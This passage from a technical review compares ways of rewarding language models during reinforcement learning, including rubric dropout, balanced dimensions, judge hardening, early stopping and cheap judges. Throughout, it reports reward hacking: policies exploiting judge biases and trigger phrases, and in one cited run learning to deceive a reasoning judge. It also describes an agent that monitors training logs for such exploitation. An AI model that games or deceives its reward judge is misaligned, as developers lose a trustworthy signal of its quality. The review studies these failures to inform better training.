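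Højmark and colleagues found that none of the other explanations they examined, including that a later checkpoint might absorb the documents better, adequately accounted for the change. The method also worked on most models that they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, although it often failed to detect a preference for users. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe o3 as OpenAI released it.

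A more exact reward may not remove reward-seeking. A model that acts on correct predictions of what its judge will reward earns the full reward, so training doesn't push it to change. If the judge is imperfect, such a model might also find exploits sooner than it would by trial and error.

### Testing the remedies

Most proposed remedies try to make the reward harder to exploit and don't address reward-seeking itself. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because the same shortcut earns reward at every training step. Their method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step. The judge scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them, and the method requires no extra judge calls.

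Suppose each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped. One answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. Both still lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer's lead and 1 point for the second's. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, which may slow the spread of narrow shortcuts. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

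They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table shows Claude's scores at the best checkpoint and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
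| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most gave an even worse score, 27.0, perhaps because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

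Dropout is less effective when a rubric has redundant criteria. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, that requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%. Yang and colleagues found that removing them together improved late scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes they tried.

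*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) examines the criteria behind the total score, sorting those for chat prompts into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total rose during training, scores for communication style stagnated and those for conciseness fell. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the total, so the policy could raise it by neglecting the others.

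Their remedy is to calculate a separate advantage for each dimension and average them with equal weight. Suppose a rubric has eight content criteria and two style criteria, each worth 1 point. One answer meets all the content criteria but neither style criterion, and another meets five content criteria and both style criteria. The totals are 8 and 7, so ordinary training favors the first. Averaging the separate advantages instead produces a tie, because each answer wins one dimension.

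Xia and colleagues compared this with dropout on Qwen3-4B. The scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Training | Arena-Hard v2.0 | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rubric score | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% of criteria dropped | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% of criteria dropped | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

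Balancing did best on all four, though it barely beat dropout in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. The gain on GPQA Diamond is the most convincing because the policy cannot raise a multiple-choice score by fooling a judge. But equal weights can override the rubric writer's priorities, for instance by making style count as much as safety. Calculating advantages within each dimension can also magnify a trivial difference, as GRPO does with nearly equal scores.

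Neither method can reward a quality that the rubric omits. Xia and colleagues try to fill such gaps with a reward model trained on preferences. They first subtract the part of its score that the rubric's dimensions already predict. They report that combining the two rewards produces better chat responses than using either alone. But the remainder may include the reward model's own biases as well as the missing qualities.

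Stronger judges reduce exploitation more directly. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues replaced their small judge with a 30-billion-parameter model, the best true reward rose from 0.704 to 0.871, close to the result with unit tests. The main obstacle is cost, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

Developers can also harden a judge by training it to reject known exploits. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found other triggers that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time. The experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge, so it is unclear how well hardening works elsewhere.

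Occasional use of a trusted checker can limit the damage without removing the exploit. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker every tenth step, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. The policies kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. The run that had collapsed needed the exact checker every second step.

Early stopping accepts that the judge has flaws and tries to end training before the policy exploits them too much. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They give the policy the rubric, sample ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

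Δ = average per token of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)]

Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the weak judge's medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of Δ gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the highest training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. Δ was an accurate signal of when to stop, but the choice made little difference because the panel's scores mostly levelled off and did not fall far.

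Stopping at the right time would have mattered much more in Yang and colleagues' science runs. The best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Picking the best of some 30 checkpoints inflates that score, but probably not by ten points. An automated monitor could also warn of exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs without access to the judge, and according to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias. However, choosing a checkpoint by a reference judge's scores works only if those scores fall when quality does. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave rose as the policy learned to deceive it.

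## What broader coverage gains and costs

Developers could avoid exploitable judges by training only on tasks that a program can check, if the resulting skills carried over to other tasks. Akter and colleagues' data blends only partly show whether they do, because a program supplied every reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately, which is necessary to find out whether an inexact reward over many domains beats an exact one over few.

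### Varying the prompts and the reward

The prompts came from three sources, with 5,000 from each: competition mathematics, General-Reasoner's questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. A rule checked the mathematics answers, and General-Reasoner's small verifier compared answers to its questions with reference answers. A Skywork reward model could score answers to any of the prompts without using a reference answer. Each run used proximal policy optimization to train Qwen3-4B-Base for 60 rounds with the same settings.

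The table gives some of the results. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
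| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Scores in mathematics and code depended little on either choice. The policy trained on chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, nearly matched the policy trained on mathematics with a rule-based reward. The mathematics policy initially led on the AIME competition problems, but when Yin and colleagues repeated the two runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, the chat policy scored 15.7% and the mathematics policy 13.5%.

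They suggest that a strong reward model may recognize correct reasoning. But training may have mainly brought out abilities that Qwen already had, as it did when Lv and colleagues rewarded only stock phrases. Several results fit this second explanation. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score to 76.4%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained little from any of the four combinations tested, scoring 43.6% before training and 42.6% to 47.8% afterwards. With 32 attempts at each problem from AIME 2026, the untrained Qwen model solved 36.7%, more than the mathematics policy (30.0%) or the chat policy (26.7%). That exam has only 30 problems, though, and both policies outscored the untrained model over three years of exams combined. A run with random rewards would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Yin and colleagues did not include one.

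Some of the improvement in code probably comes from better formatting. The mathematics policy scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through its prompts and 81.1% after five, too large a rise to come from better programming alone. In mathematics, the improvement came mostly from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of MATH-500 problems to about 20%, while correct solutions with badly formatted answers never exceeded 1.8%.

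The experiment therefore shows that a Qwen model reaches roughly the same level in mathematics after a short training run with either kind of reward. It is weaker evidence about long runs on hard problems, where a policy has more to learn and more time to exploit its reward model. For example, none of Wang, Hao and colleagues' policies began to exploit a known bias within the first 60 steps.

Both the prompts and the reward affected performance on open-ended requests. The two policies trained with verifiers scored 29.9 and 35.1 on AlpacaEval. General-Reasoner's own model, trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3, so more data of the same kind did not help. Replacing the rule with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added 4.4 points, perhaps because answers to a competition problem differ mainly in correctness. On the many-subject questions, the reward model added 12.7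 points, and the score rose further as chat requests replaced mathematics problems. The reward model therefore helped mainly by letting the policy train on prompts that no verifier could score.

Even training with verifiers raised the score far above the untrained model's 4.3, but much of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. A quarter of the untrained model's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with about 3% after training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, rose only from 20.8 to about 23 with a verifier. With chat prompts and the reward model, it reached 35.1.

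### How much of the gain is shared taste

Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the answers for both chat benchmarks, and no people compared them. Its judgments may depend on the same features as the reward model's scores, whether or not those features make an answer better.

Longer answers are an obvious possible explanation for the chat policy's higher scores. Its typical AlpacaEval answer had 729 tokens, compared with about 435 for the policies trained with verifiers. But the chat policy still led the mathematics policy by 77.0 to 62.8 on the version of Arena-Hard that corrects for length and formatting. That correction can't remove a shared bias toward a confident tone or a certain way of opening an answer.

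Changing the judge is a broader test. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same policies, the chat policy's lead over the two verifier policies shrank from 26–31 points to 11–13 on AlpacaEval, and from 14–15 points to about 8 on Arena-Hard. Gemini also graded every policy much more strictly, which by itself shrinks the differences between win rates. Converting the win rates to differences in Bradley–Terry scores roughly corrects for this. By that measure, the lead over the mathematics policy fell from 1.31 to 1.05 on AlpacaEval and from 0.77 to 0.33 on Arena-Hard. Most of the AlpacaEval lead remains under the new judge, but less than half of the Arena-Hard lead does.

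Two judge models that agree may still share a mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated. If the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.44, nine judges would be worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent votes.

Human comparisons from other experiments suggest that such gains are partly real but vary in size. Annotators clearly preferred stories from Motwani and colleagues' trained policy, while Jia and colleagues' evaluators usually saw no difference. A policy can also score better on chat while losing general knowledge, as one of Bhaskar and colleagues' policies did. Yin and colleagues did not test for this.

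### Combining exact and inexact rewards

Developers can use both kinds of reward. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite work that used programs to check closed questions and rubrics to score open ones. In that work, the mixture did better than either reward alone.

Yin and colleagues' results are less clear. With half mathematics and half chat prompts, using the reward model for everything gave 78.6% on MATH-500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Switching the mathematics half to the rule gave 81.0% and 46.5. A second run with the reward model alone scored 80.6% and 52.5, so the gain in mathematics may be chance, but the loss on AlpacaEval is too large to dismiss as chance. That loss may come from how they combined the rewards. They divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the rule's 0 and 1, and a different divisor would have changed how strongly the chat prompts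 influenced training.

Applying the rewards one after the other avoids this problem, but the order matters. Training with the rule first and the reward model second gave the best MATH-500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2%. That run also scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. When the order was reversed, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. Both sequences had twice as much training as the single runs, which may explain some of the gain in mathematics. DeepSeek also left its learned reward models until the end when it trained R1.

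### How exact a judge has to be

If inexact rewards are worth using, developers need to know how much to spend on making them more exact. After the earlier experiments with artificial noise, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested real judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on HealthBench and on PRBench's finance and legal questions, which also have rubrics. They screened 52 judges and chose 12 to use in training.

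Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges. They graded the trained policies, and they also marked a separate set of answers to show how often each training judge agreed with them. The table shows seven of the 12 judges, with scores on HealthBench's hard tasks:

| Judge in training | Agreement with reference judges | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
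| None (untrained model) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2-24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

A model's agreement with the reference judges was at best a rough guide to how well policies trained with it would score. Qwen3-Next-80B agreed with them much less often than gpt-oss-20b did, but the 8B policies trained with the two scored almost the same. The inexpensive Gemma models did at least as well as Grok 4.20, which costs about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B.

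Two judges seriously harmed some policies. LFM2-24B, which was barely better than chance, still improved the 8B policy on the hard tasks but ruined the smallest policy, whose average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3-8B left policies of all three sizes worse than before training, even though it agreed with the reference judges 77% of the time. Plesner and colleagues could not explain this failure.

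The choice of judge looks more important on easier tasks, where it determined whether training helped small models at all. On a mixture of hard and ordinary HealthBench tasks, the untrained 4B and 1.7B models already scored 0.38 and 0.29. Training improved the 4B model with only three of eight judges, and the 1.7B model with only three of 11. The same three judges, the two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded both times.

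#### What the savings are

At the recorded prices, grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with gpt-oss-20b. A run of 100 steps produces about 96,000 answers, which would cost roughly $12,800, $43 and $8 to grade. Most of the saving comes from cheaper tokens, since Claude used only about four times as many tokens as Gemma, partly because it marked one criterion per call while the training judges marked up to three.

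Plesner and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing a judge for the 8B policy, averaging over all three subjects:

| Choice of judge | Saving on grading | Average shortfall from the best judge tested | Share of possible improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 1.0 point | 95% |
| Cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement | 99.7% | 2.7 points | 82% |

Some losses are larger than the averages suggest. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, the cheaper choice fell 6.2 points short and kept only 46% of the possible improvement. The researchers also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how its policies performed, so its shortfall would probably be larger on a new task.

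The savings are calculated from the reference judges' prices, but nobody trained a policy with a reference judge. The results show that cheap judges can match the other judges used for training, but not whether Claude Opus 4.6 would have produced a better policy. Plesner and colleagues also did not test for reward hacking, where Mahmoud and colleagues had found a stronger judge most useful. On PRBench, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge. The added length might be useful detail or padding that the judges reward.

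They also looked for a measure that would predict a judge's usefulness. When they left out the Qwen3-8B judge, agreement accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge, and how consistently a judge repeated its own verdicts accounted for less than 1%. But when they included that judge, no measure accounted for more than about 10% among the 8B policies. So screening judges on a fixed set of answers can catch a very weak one like LFM2-24B, but a short trial run is a safer way to catch a failure like Qwen3-8B's.

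#### Thresholds for mathematics

Experiments in mathematics seem to require a much more accurate judge. Gupta and Joshi cite harm from judges that were 81% accurate or less and improvement from judges that were 92% accurate or more. These figures come from *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of whether judges can tell if an answer matches a reference. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several language models as judges, including Llama-3.2-3B (61.0% accurate), Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%).

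No judge with an accuracy between 81% and 92% was tested, so a threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The judges also differed in ways other than accuracy. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, so a judge that is good enough for questions with answer keys may be too weak for questions without them.

These percentages don't apply to rubrics. Gemma 4 26B produced some of the best health policies with 79% agreement, below the level that did harm in mathematics. One reason is that health criteria leave more room for disagreement. The reference judges agreed with one another on only 84% to 91% of them, so 79% is closer to the best any judge could achieve. A rubric also combines verdicts on about a dozen criteria, so some errors cancel out, whereas one wrong verdict on a mathematics answer reverses its whole reward.

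#### The direction of a judge's errors

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured this for citations in research reports. They built a long report on 25 topics and deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook, a relevant source that contradicts the claim. Eight judges decided whether each of 624 citations was relevant and whether it supported the claim, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human-reviewed labels.

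The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. On relevance, GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, had the highest F1 score, 0.908. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts, and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 14 times as much as GPT-5-mini and scored 0.700. On factual support, the differences between judges were small enough to be due to chance.

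The judges caught 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the citations that supported their claims and gpt-oss-120b rejected 47%, although the two had similar F1 scores (0.671 and 0.649). Leung and colleagues warn that a policy trained with such a strict judge might learn to hedge or to cite less. They did not train a policy to test this, and all of their citations came from a single report.

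Rubric judges usually err toward leniency. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Mahmoud and colleagues in which the weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of unmet science criteria but wrongly rejected only 4.4% of met ones. The judges in the citation study may have been too strict partly because their instructions told them to consider whether a "relevant" source supported the claim, although support was supposed to be a separate question. Developers can correct a fault like that by rewriting the instructions, without paying for a larger judge.

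### The four approaches compared

The table lists this extra running time alongside the other differences between the four approaches. The percentages for model verifiers come from the TinyV experiments and Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs. The figure for reward models comes from Yin and colleagues, whose run on mathematics prompts took 3.0 hours with the reward model and 2.6 with the rule.

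| Approach | What it needs | Tasks it reaches | Typical error | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshape the task for a program | Text or preferences that can be turned into questions with stored answers | Short answers directly; longer texts through a substitute task | Wrong labels; learning the substitute instead of the real task | Almost nothing per answer, after the cost of building the tasks |
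| Match a reference | A trusted answer to every prompt | Exam-style questions in most subjects | Rules reject right answers; models accept wrong ones | 6% to 26% more training time for a model that backs up a rule |
| Score with a rubric | Good criteria and a judge | Advice, explanations, reports and some writing | Credit for unmet criteria; neglect of whatever the rubric omits | About $0.08 to $0.77 per 1,000 answers with cheap judges, over $100 with the most expensive |
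| Judge the whole answer | Prompts and a reward model or judge | Almost any request | Rewarding length, style or other features the judge happens to like | About 15% more training time for a reward model; up to 28 comparisons for eight answers |

Developers may be able to avoid the cost of running a rubric judge. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric training as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks and proposes a method that doesn't use a judge. A model writes better answers when its prompt includes the rubric, and the method trains it to do as well when the rubric is absent. Developers still need a good rubric for the training.

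### How laboratories divide tasks among rewards

Companies that publish their methods generally use exact checks where they can and judges elsewhere, as StepFun did for Step 3.5 Flash. Moonshot AI had earlier done the same for *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, the developers used programs to check mathematics, code and logic puzzles. For creative writing and other subjective requests, the model compared pairs of its own answers against a rubric.

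Microsoft AI (2026) gives a more detailed account of MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model built in-house. The company trained three specialist models separately: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. The reward came from running code, from a prompted judge or from a trained reward model, depending on the task.

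The science specialist trained the longest and only on questions with reference answers or tests. Mathematical software or a judge compared its final answers with the references, and programs tested its code. A third of the source problems asked for proofs and about a tenth were multiple-choice. To get enough usable questions, Microsoft AI rewrote most of these to have a definite answer and dropped those it could not convert. It also had four models attempt the questions, partly to find and remove faulty reference answers.

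This produced more than 5 million training examples, but most were in the subjects where exact checking was already easiest. Mathematics, physics and chemistry made up 83% of the problems, biology 1.9% and economics 0.7%.

For all three specialists, the task reward was only part of the total:

R = R_task + w_lang · R_lang − w_len · R_len

R_lang rewards reasoning in English, because mixing languages had made training unstable. R_len penalizes length in proportion to how often the policy solves the problem. The company used a weight of 0.25 for most of training. At that weight, an answer half the maximum length loses 0.10 on a problem the policy solves 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solves 10% of the time. The policy can therefore reason at length on problems it rarely solves.

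For safety, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a single reward that penalized both unsafe help and needless refusal, according to how much harm could result. With separate rewards, a policy might have raised its safety score by refusing more requests.

Microsoft AI then trained one model to imitate the three specialists and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. Because it had trained the specialists separately, the company did not have to put exact and inexact rewards on the same scale for most of the training, and could avoid arbitrary choices like Yin and colleagues' division by 20.
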